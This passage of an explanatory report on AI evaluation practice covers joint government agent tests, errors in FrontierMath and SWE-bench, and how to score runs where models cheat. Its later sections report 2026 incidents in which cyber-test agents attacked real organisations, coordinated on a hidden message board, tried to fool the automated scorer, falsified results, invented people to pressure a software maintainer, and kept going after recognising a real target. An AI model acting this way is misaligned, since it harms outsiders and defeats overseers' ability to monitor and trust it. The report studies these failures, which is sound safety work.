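Human reviewers also disagreed with one another, for example on whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some of their disagreement with the automatic graders therefore comes from cases with no obvious right answer.

#### Settings in the cyber tests

UK AISI led the second half, on cyberattacks, and ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office. Other members helped analyse the results. Two open models, E and F, attempted the 40 Cybench tasks and 79 easier ones from the Intercode benchmark. The choice of benchmark affected scores far more than any setting did. Both models solved around 10% of Cybench and more than half of Intercode.

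Neither rewording the instructions nor removing the agents' tool for running Python had a significant effect. Without the tool, the agents ran Python from the command line. But on Intercode this workaround increased token use 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F, so with a tight token budget, removing the tool could have turned successes into failures.

The transcripts also changed how the testers understood the token limit. Model E ran out of tokens in 81% of its failures on Cybench. Based on that figure alone, its true success rate could have been anywhere from about 10% to over 80%. But doubling the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 5 million barely raised the success rate, because Model E kept repeating plans that had already failed. UK AISI later found that larger token budgets help, but it tested newer models.

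The transcripts also revealed faults in the tests. One Intercode task gave the agent the wrong name for a file, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Neither model succeeded at another task, and the transcripts showed an agent failing to download a file that a person could open in an ordinary browser. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. These figures are rough because a model may encounter a fault but fail for another reason.

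#### An error in the joint findings

Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected the two models differently. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score on Intercode by 39%, while Model F's hardly changed. The testers had configured Model F to choose each token from the 64 most likely candidates, which limits how random its output can get. Model E had no such restriction, so the same temperature did not make the two models' output equally random.

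The report's list of key findings reverses this result, describing Model F as the one that declined and Model E as largely unaffected. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary for a wider audience, contains the same reversal. The statistical model and two further analyses in the full report all indicate that Model E declined, so someone probably swapped the labels when writing the list. The practical advice, to tune the temperature for each model before testing, is sound either way. But participants from nine institutions didn't catch the mistake, and readers who don't know which models E and F are can't check it against their own results.

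### Cooperation after 2025

The US is not among the participants in the 2025 agent exercise. However, it attended the network's meeting that July, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and the exercise used CAISI's version of Cybench. UK AISI therefore ran a test that its American counterpart had prepared, whereas neither institute ran the other's tests in the 2024 reports. Outsiders cannot compare the results with CAISI's own because the models are anonymous.

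UK AISI also has a partnership with its Canadian counterpart, which it announced in its *Fourth progress report* before the Seoul summit of May 2024. Such an agreement makes it easier to exchange staff, methods and results, but the public benefits only if the institutes publish something that others can compare.

Comparing the two institutes' results has become harder. UK AISI has published cyber results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from 2026. CAISI has published no assessments since the US administration stopped it from doing so in June 2026. It may have tested the same models and may have shared its results with UK AISI privately, but readers can't see whether the two institutes agree. The reports on Sonnet and o1 still appear to be the most detailed public comparison between them, and both models are now two years old.

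Company publications don't supply the missing information. In its system card for o1, which describes the company's own safety tests, OpenAI mentions that the two institutes tested the model but leaves out their results.

### What the institutes keep secret, and why

UK AISI withheld its biology findings from both 2024 reports. It also published the success rates of its main attack on Sonnet's safeguards without describing the attack. The reports don't explain these decisions, but the case for them is strong. Details of which steps a model can help with in making a pathogen would be useful to someone trying to make one, and a description of a working attack could help others get past a model's safeguards. Publishing only the success rates shows the public that the safeguards are weak without revealing how to defeat them.

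Secrecy also keeps tasks out of models' training data. UK AISI found that Sonnet did slightly worse on private cyber tasks than on public ones. This gap is consistent with the model having seen some of the public tasks, but UK AISI cautioned that the sets were small and differed in other ways.

National security also limits what institutes can share with each other. For o1, cyber specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts and judged how realistic the tasks were. Such specialists may know from classified work how real attackers operate, and can't necessarily explain their judgement to a foreign institute. Governments also employ hackers, who can use a list of attacks that a model can carry out. A government therefore has reason to share such a list with a close ally before sharing it with a network of nine or ten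 members.

Agreements with companies also restrict what an institute can pass on. Both 2024 reports describe a limited period of access before release, and the version of o1 that the institutes tested lacked some of the safeguards the public version had. A third institute could not have repeated those tests without its own arrangement with OpenAI. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect unreleased products, and without that protection they might refuse to give early access.

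Governments can check each other's tests without making the tasks or transcripts public. Two allied institutes could exchange private tasks, or send staff to read each other's transcripts. Outsiders would then have to trust that the check took place and that someone acted on it.

The GSM8K dispute suggests an easier safeguard. Each institute could run the same small public test, with the same settings, on every model it examines, and publish the score alongside its own results. If two institutes' scores on this test differed by several points, they would have reason to check their set-ups for faults, and could do so without revealing any private tasks. The test would not catch mistakes in the private tasks, which only someone with permission to read them can find.

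## Faulty test questions and cheating models

A mistake in a test question affects everyone who uses it. If the answer key is wrong, two evaluators with different staff, software and funders will both mark a correct answer as a failure, and their agreement will make the false result look more reliable. METR removed or repaired dozens of its own tasks in January 2026, partly because of such faults. Reports that year described far more errors in FrontierMath and SWE-bench, two benchmarks that developers and evaluators share.

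### Errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems

A model taking FrontierMath can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns its answer. It gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise, however good its reasoning was. This makes scoring quick and consistent, but a correct solution can score zero if the problem statement or reference answer contains an error.

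In January 2026 Epoch AI repaired two problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. One problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI regraded the models' saved answers and credited five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The other problem was worded incorrectly, which made the old answers unusable. Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and two solved it. Tier 4 had 48 private problems, so each was worth about two percentage points.

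Epoch AI also found an error in one of its public sample problems. Several models had correctly answered the question as misprinted.

These repairs were a small part of what was needed. On 11 May, Epoch AI added a notice to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the benchmark's overview page, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores once people had checked the flags. It released the corrected version on 12 June, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported "small but critical errors" in 42% of the problems.

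Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the number of problems corrected and removed. Old and new results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro show the effect on scores. The old results come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the new ones from Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter on benchmark results.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the old version | 300 | 50 |
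| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% |
| Problems in the new version | 295 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, old version | 50% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, new version | 82% | 59% |

The errors alone could explain nearly all of the rise. Suppose GPT-5.4 Pro solved 82% of the sound problems in Tiers 1–3 and got no credit for the faulty ones. Since 57% of the problems were sound, its old score would have been 82% of 57%, or 47%, close to the 50% it actually got. The same calculation for Tier 4 gives 36%, and the actual score was 38%.

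On that assumption, a perfect model would have scored only 57% on the old Tiers 1–3. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% would then have been close to the highest score available, and it would be wrong to conclude from it that the model still couldn't solve half the benchmark.

Scores rose for all models, but Epoch AI found that their ranking stayed similar, as one would expect if the faults had lowered every model's score. The faults would also have made the models look closer together than they were. For example, if 43% of the test is broken, a model that can solve 90% of sound problems scores about 51% and one that can solve 60% scores about 34%, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 17.

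Comparing scores across the two versions can also mislead. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4, while an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored below 10% in early 2026, before the correction. Even if Opus 4.5 got no credit on the faulty problems and would have solved the corrected ones at the same rate as the rest, its corrected score would be at most about 16%. Most of the improvement is therefore real, but readers can only work this out if they know that the two scores come from different versions.

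### Who could have found the errors sooner

Outside mathematicians could read only 12 of the 350 FrontierMath problems, while OpenAI could read nearly all of them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3. By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in those tiers and solutions to 237 of them, as well as 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with their solutions. The people best placed to notice a wrong answer were therefore at Epoch AI, which had made the test, and at OpenAI, whose models were tested on it. The two organizations worked together on the 2026 audit.

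OpenAI's access also raises the concern that its models might do better on problems the company has seen. Epoch AI tested this by comparing GPT-5.4 Pro's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its results on problems whose solutions Epoch AI had held back. In Tiers 1–3, the model solved 52% of the first group and 42% of the second. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the first and 55% of the second. The differences go in opposite directions, and Epoch AI found neither statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison used the old version of the benchmark, whose faulty problems could have hidden a real difference if they were split unevenly between the groups.

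An AI model checking for errors is most likely to question an answer key when its own answer differs, so it may miss problems on which it makes the same mistake as the key. Any bias in what it flags would tend to favour models similar to it. Human checking reduces this risk because a mathematician has to agree that the key is wrong. The results also show no sign that the audit favoured OpenAI, since, when the corrected benchmark launched, an Anthropic model led both parts.

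Epoch AI publicized the correction well. It warned readers a month before it had new scores, gave the number of problems it corrected and removed, and kept the old results on separate pages labelled "(v1, old)". But the changelog on the old Tier 4 page has no entries after January, so the label is the only warning for readers who arrive there from a search engine. The label also doesn't carry over to other sites that republish the scores. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data, still described the old set of 300 problems on 1 August, seven weeks after the correction. In mid-November, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) listed no further corrections.

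### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. Its makers took reported problems from 12 open-source Python projects, and the changes people made to fix them. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and writes its own change. That change must then pass two sets of automated tests that the model can't see, one to check that it solves the problem and the other to check that it breaks nothing else.

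The original SWE-bench, from 2023, had many unfair tests. In 2024 OpenAI paid software engineers to review 1,699 of its problems, with three engineers checking each one, and kept 500. This smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of coding ability. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the slowdown.

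OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports what it found. Its model o3 had attempted every problem 64 times, and OpenAI picked the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Approximate number |
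|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features the description never mentions | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

One problem requires a change to pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of programs. The original fix added a function called "get_annotation", and the tests need a function with that name, but the problem description never mentions it. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails because the tests can't start. Another problem comes from a fix for three separate faults in a mathematical function. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often repair the described fault and still fail.

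OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of all 500. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, slightly above the 80.9% the best model had reached.

OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems, which o3 solved reliably. Their tests must accept at least one solution, but they might also accept wrong ones, which would make scores too high. An audit of failures misses this fault because it finds only those that make scores too low.

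#### Models that had seen the answers

Some models solved problems that should have been almost impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought linked the setting to around version 4.1 of Django, the software it was repairing. It could supply the setting because its training had included information about later versions of Django.

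To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given the problem and its solution, and could change its approach over 15 turns. Another model judged how much the answers revealed, and a third model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models questioned could reproduce details of some problems. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini wrote out the description and the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word.

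This kind of exposure, called contamination, raises scores, while unfair tests lower them. The two errors don't simply cancel out, because contamination helps most on problems with unfair tests. If two models are equally skilled but only one has seen the solutions, both may solve a sound problem, but when a test requires an unmentioned function name, only a model that remembers the name can pass. As scores approach the limit set by the faulty problems, further gains increasingly reflect memory of the solutions.

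FrontierMath and SWE-bench have opposite weaknesses. SWE-bench's problems are public, so any programmer can check OpenAI's two examples, but models have trained on the solutions. Most of FrontierMath is private, which keeps it out of ordinary training data, but so few people could see the problems that more than 100 errors remained for over a year.

#### The replacement has faults too

In February OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found less contamination and no model that could reproduce a complete solution word for word. It withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. This is nearly twice the share of known faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified, although the true share in Verified could be higher.

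This problem also affects other evaluators' findings. McFadyen and colleagues used 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks in their study of token budgets and found that nearly doubling the budget raised scores by only 0.3 points. If about 30 of those tasks were broken, extra tokens would not have helped on them. The result may still hold for the other 70, but it is weaker evidence that software tasks in general need no more than the usual budget.

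OpenAI has an interest in these scores because it sells models that compete on them. A developer can choose which benchmark to audit and when, and OpenAI audited Verified when scores had nearly stopped rising. It also chose which problems to audit based on where its own model failed. But OpenAI had created Verified, so the audit exposed mistakes in its own earlier work, and it published evidence of contamination in its own model. It also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after five months.

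Epoch AI rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in September 2026, which supports OpenAI's main conclusion. Epoch AI develops no competing model, but it does paid work for OpenAI. Its verdict is more convincing alongside the public examples, which readers can assess without trusting either organisation.

Faulty tests also matter for safety. OpenAI uses coding results in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding what safeguards a model needs. If broken questions keep every score below 84%, a model can become much more capable while its score barely changes, and a company watching that score would be slow to react.

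### Three ways to count a cheating run

Cheating creates a different problem. Suppose a model has to write a program that predicts a shop's sales, and the scorer compares the predictions with the real figures in a hidden file. The model finds the file and copies the figures. Its predictions are perfect, but they don't show whether it can predict sales. An evaluator can count the run as a failure or a success, or discard it.

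These rules produced METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and over 270 hours. A small invented example shows how the figures can spread so far. A model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. It solves 30 honestly, fails 40 honestly and cheats its way to a pass in the other 30. The last column assumes a curve with a steepness β of 0.6, roughly the value for Claude Opus 4.6:

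| Treatment of the 30 cheating runs | Success rate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 30 of 100, or 30% | about 2 h |
| Discard | 30 of 70, or 43% | about 5 h |
| Count as successes | 60 of 100, or 60% | about 16 h |

The success rate doubles from the first row to the last, but the time horizon grows eightfold. A modest change in the success rate moves the 50% point a long way because the curve is so shallow.

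Counting cheating as failure suits someone who wants to hand work to a model, since a copied answer is useless to them. But it treats every cheating run as proof that the model couldn't do the task. If the model in the example could have solved the tasks in half of its 30 cheating runs without the shortcut, its real success rate would be 45%, and its horizon would be almost six hours instead of two. Under METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February.

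Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done as well on the tasks where it cheated as on the rest. But a model may cheat mainly when it gets stuck, in which case discarding those runs removes attempts it was about to fail and makes it look better than it is. If the model cheats in all six attempts at a 20-hour task, discarding them also leaves no evidence about that task, and the curve at that length depends on the remaining tasks. This loss of data is why METR's 71-hour figure had such a wide confidence interval.

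Counting cheating as success gives the highest time horizon, but that estimate would be right only if the model could have completed all the same tasks without cheating. An evaluator worried about dangerous behaviour might still want to know how often a model cheats, because finding and hiding an exploit takes skill. But a time horizon is a poor measure of that skill, which is different from the skill needed to do eight hours of honest programming.

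METR considered none of its three figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, entirely because of the scoring rule. The longest tasks in the suite take about 30 hours, so the figures of 71 and 270 hours are guesses about longer tasks that METR never set. The 11.3-hour figure is within the suite's range, but it depends on METR having found all the cheating, some of which GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden.

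Publishing all three results was more useful than publishing one, because a reader who saw only "11.3 hours" would have had no reason to suspect that the choice of rule mattered so much.

### Reading the transcripts

Evaluators find most cheating by reading transcripts. They also find faulty questions this way, such as one in the international agent tests that had a wrongly named file. They can't tell from a final score alone whether a model failed because it lacked a skill or because a tool was broken, or whether it passed by using the skill or by copying the answer.

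CAISI has published an account of cheating in its own agent tests. It used AI tools to search the transcripts of past and current evaluations. In hacking puzzles, models looked up other people's solutions on the internet, or crashed a server by flooding it with requests when the task was to exploit a particular weakness. In coding tests, some looked up newer versions of the software in which the bug was already fixed. CAISI advised other evaluators to review transcripts and to design tasks that leave less room for shortcuts.

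Cutting off the internet would prevent models from looking up answers, but it would also make the test less realistic, because real programmers and hackers use the internet. An evaluator can instead block particular sites, or tell the model which sources it may not use and treat any breach as cheating. A stated rule also makes the transcripts easier to judge. In some cyber evaluations, models with internet access went beyond looking up answers and acted on real systems outside the test.

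AI search tools reduce the number of transcripts people have to read, but people still need to check the flagged ones. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 runs, about as many as METR collects for one model, and the model cheats in 30. A search tool catches 90% of the cheating runs and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags 27 cheating runs and about 49 honest ones, so people have 76 transcripts to read instead of 1,000. If they accepted every flag without reading, they would wrongly penalise more honest runs than cheating runs they caught. The tool would also miss three cheating runs. If all three were on the longest tasks, where a suite has few successes, they could noticeably lengthen the time horizon.

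Some cases remain unclear even after a careful reading. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem in FrontierMath that no model had solved before. Epoch AI investigated and concluded that the model had apparently found a 2011 preprint, a paper posted before formal review, that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. A mathematician who did the same would be praised for knowing the literature, but the problem was meant to test whether a model could do the work itself.

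## Tests in which models reached real systems

In several cybersecurity tests in 2026, models broke into or tried to break into computers belonging to people who had no part in the tests. The models had been assigned to attack computers, and the people running the tests had failed to keep them away from real ones. Such errors spoil the test's score and also harm outsiders, who may not know about the test.

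### How one disclosure led to another

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, made the first public report on 16 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it said that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems and that it had told law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible. The agents belonged to OpenAI and were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI did not yet know its agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

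The two companies found the connection by comparing records. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its research systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins during its own response to the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI published its first account on 21 July and later added dated updates. Dubach defends this practice in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* because it preserves what the companies knew at each stage.

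OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had found six runs, across three incidents, in which Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest dated from April. When it published on 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

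Meta disclosed an incident on 5 August, and in September Google confirmed one from a test in May. Given the timing, both may have searched because others had, but Anthropic is the only company that clearly began its search because of someone else's disclosure. UK AISI found its own incident through a security alert.

| Test | When the models acted | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
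|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic | from April | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| UK AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | before publication | 4 August |
| Meta | unclear | unclear | unclear | 5 August |
| Google | May | unclear | unclear | September |

OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all published within about a week of discovering what had happened. The longer delays came before discovery. Anthropic, for example, took about three months to discover its earliest incident. Google confirmed what had happened in its test at least three months afterward, but the dates don't show when it found out.

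The date for OpenAI is also generous, because its staff had seen parts of the problem much earlier. In late May an internal team noticed an agent reaching the internet without permission and using an improvised message board. On 27 June responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal software store. OpenAI shut the store down, fixed the flaw it knew about and resumed its cyber tests two days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed within the week. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It first described the May events publicly at a security conference on 5 August, ten weeks after its team saw them.

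Information about the incidents also seems not to have reached other evaluators who could have used it. UK AISI's agents began acting against real people on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. Nearly all of the incidents at the institute involved Claude Mythos 5. By 24 July, Anthropic had stopped its own cyber tests and knew that the same model had attacked real systems. Anthropic lists Irregular, the three organisations and the operators of a public software registry among those it notified, but not other evaluators who were testing the model. It may have warned UK AISI privately, but if so, the warning did not stop the institute's runs.

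### Irregular and its clients

All three of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests it ran with Irregular, the for-profit security tester. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment Irregular provided did have access. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and acknowledges that either could have caught it by checking the connections beforehand or reading the records of the runs more closely. In one test, Irregular had also given its fictional target company a name that matched a real website, and Claude attacked the real company in four runs.

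EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed a misconfiguration on its evaluator's side caused the incident with its Muse Spark model. The evaluator was Irregular, which also ran Google's test in May. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model also compromised an outside organisation during testing with Irregular. OpenAI treats that incident as separate from the Hugging Face break-in.

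Irregular told Semafor that this was not "a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that it had no "current open issues". The first claim agrees with Anthropic's account, in which the models used an open connection and basic methods. But it defends Irregular less well than it defends the models, because it means nothing had been stopping them. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Irregular had since cut off internet access for every model it tests, and would not restore it until it had a new way to contain the models.

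Four companies used the same evaluator, Irregular, so one faulty set-up could affect them all. The developers relied on Irregular to seal the test environment and didn't check that it had, although outside testing is supposed to catch what a developer's own staff miss. One advantage of sharing an evaluator is that a fix at Irregular protects all its clients at once.

A faulty set-up explains how the models got onto the internet. It doesn't fully explain what they did there, and Anthropic's three incidents differ on this point:

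- In all four runs of the first, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real. None of the runs stopped for that reason.
- In the second, Mythos 5 reasoned early on that if the internet were real, publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the system's date was in 2026. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour.
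- In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application, worked out that the company was real, and stopped.

Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software and settings around the model. That seems fair for the third incident but is harder to accept for the first, where the model kept going after it had identified a real target. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, though it acknowledges that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The newest model was run only once, which is little reason for encouragement.

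### UK AISI's 122 runs

UK AISI's case differs because the institute had deliberately switched on internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. Seven models made 122 attempts in total. The institute had also turned off the developers' misuse filters, as it usually does.

On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Within an hour they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They then checked the records of every run and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, though it acknowledges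 that some of the other actions had limited real effects.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs, or about one run in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates are less informative than they look, because the usual statistics assume that runs are separate attempts, and these were not. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. A capability score would have the same problem if one agent finished a task using what another had left behind, because its success wouldn't show what it could have done alone.

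The institute blames several of its own decisions. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement soon enough. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible without going out of bounds, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. The institute also had no monitoring of the evaluation itself, and the alert came from general security software three days after the first unsanctioned action.

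UK AISI published its account and a longer technical report on 4 August, according to RANE's *Cyber AI agents demonstrate unsanctioned deceptive activity* (2026). The institute would have struggled to keep the matter quiet, since the malicious code and false identities were on a public website, but it could have disclosed much less. Unlike its trends report, the account names the models involved. It also gives the number of runs and identifies which of the institute's choices contributed. The institute also began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

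### Two reports on the same break-in

Two accounts of the Hugging Face attack came out on 26 August, one by OpenAI and one by METR and Redwood Research. Both rely on the agents' own written reasoning, but OpenAI had a very different view of the evidence from METR and Redwood Research.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to July | mainly 7–13 July |
| Investigators | its own staff, with outside advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike | three researchers, six days on site |
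| Evidence | network logs, test runs, training runs, exchanges with Hugging Face | about 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 agent messages and files, talks with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Control of the text | OpenAI | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Main motive for the attack | finding solutions to the tasks | learning how the scorer worked |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how its evidence changed during the work. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that this selection was incomplete, and on a third visit it received an overlapping set of 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check how complete the larger collection was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace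 each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. If they had stopped after the two days originally planned, they would have based their conclusions on about a fifth of the transcripts.

Nobody could read that much material in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. METR caught the model leaving out a large amount of data in a draft chart, inventing differences between two sets of transcripts and adopting the point of view of the agents it was describing. METR saw no specific case of the model deliberately misleading it, but could not rule this out. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified some of the recorded results, apparently in small tests.

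The two reports agree on the main events. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were running an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a smaller role. The trouble usually began when an agent had a task it could not solve. Both reports find that the agents tried to deceive the automated scorer far more than they tried to deceive people. METR also searched for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

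#### Answers or the scorer

According to OpenAI's report, the agents attacked Hugging Face because they were looking for solutions and believed it might hold them. This explanation had circulated since July, and Fortune (2026) had also given it after Hugging Face published its own technical account on 29 July.

METR and Redwood disagree because of the order of events. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task in the benchmark, and the attack on Hugging Face began days later. By then they were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had concluded from the published description of ExploitGym that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their answers.

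METR had 100 agents' reasoning classified, all from the hour when most joined the attack. Each could have several motives:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or other agents' records of the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
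| Resetting the target of the task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have expressed both of the first two motives. METR's analysis also picked a main motive for each agent, choosing the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. METR did not have time to check the classifications closely, and warns that the two categories overlap, because another agent's records might reveal either an answer or how the scorer had treated it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a firmer statement from METR and Redwood to Fortune, which called the scorer "the main reason" for the attack. Their explanation is better supported, mostly because agents that already had the answers had little need to steal them. But the percentages are too rough to rely on heavily, and a substantial minority does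 seem to have been after solutions.

How to prevent these attacks depends on why agents make them. If agents attack to find answers, evaluators should keep answers off any system a model might reach. If they attack because they expect to fail a hidden check, it would help more to remove the impossible tasks and give the model a legitimate way to report that a task can't be done.

ExploitGym had many such tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. According to METR, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be attacked in the intended way, which would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks. If they are right, models have received credit for at least 70 tasks that they can't have solved as intended. This is quite possible because OpenAI's scoring checked only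 the answer, not how the model reached it. ExploitGym scores produced this way could therefore be too high.

The reports also seem to conflict over tampering. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR found falsified results in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI had given it. OpenAI may be referring to different logs, or it may mean that the logs accurately recorded whatever the compromised tools returned. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it couldn't raise the discrepancy.

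#### What the outside investigators could not examine

OpenAI set the dates and agreed on the seven questions that METR and Redwood would answer. The questions did not cover the events of May, the alerts that OpenAI's staff had dismissed, the quality of its safeguards, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Readers must rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of these matters. Much of that account embarrasses the company, which makes it easier to believe, but outsiders cannot tell whether its list of missed warnings is complete. Forlini points out that OpenAI's 37-page report omits the exact prompt given to the agents. METR supplies some of the missing detail, reporting that OpenAI instructed the agents to use only one specified flaw and warned them that any other approach would fail.

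OpenAI also limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had contained more than 100. The public report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have.

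In late July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had called for companies to log such incidents and let outsiders investigate the worst of them, including how the behaviour arose in training, which OpenAI's terms excluded. Anthropic and UK AISI also announced plans for METR to review their incidents, although UK AISI is one of METR's donors.

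## METR's investigation inside Anthropic, and evidence the public cannot see

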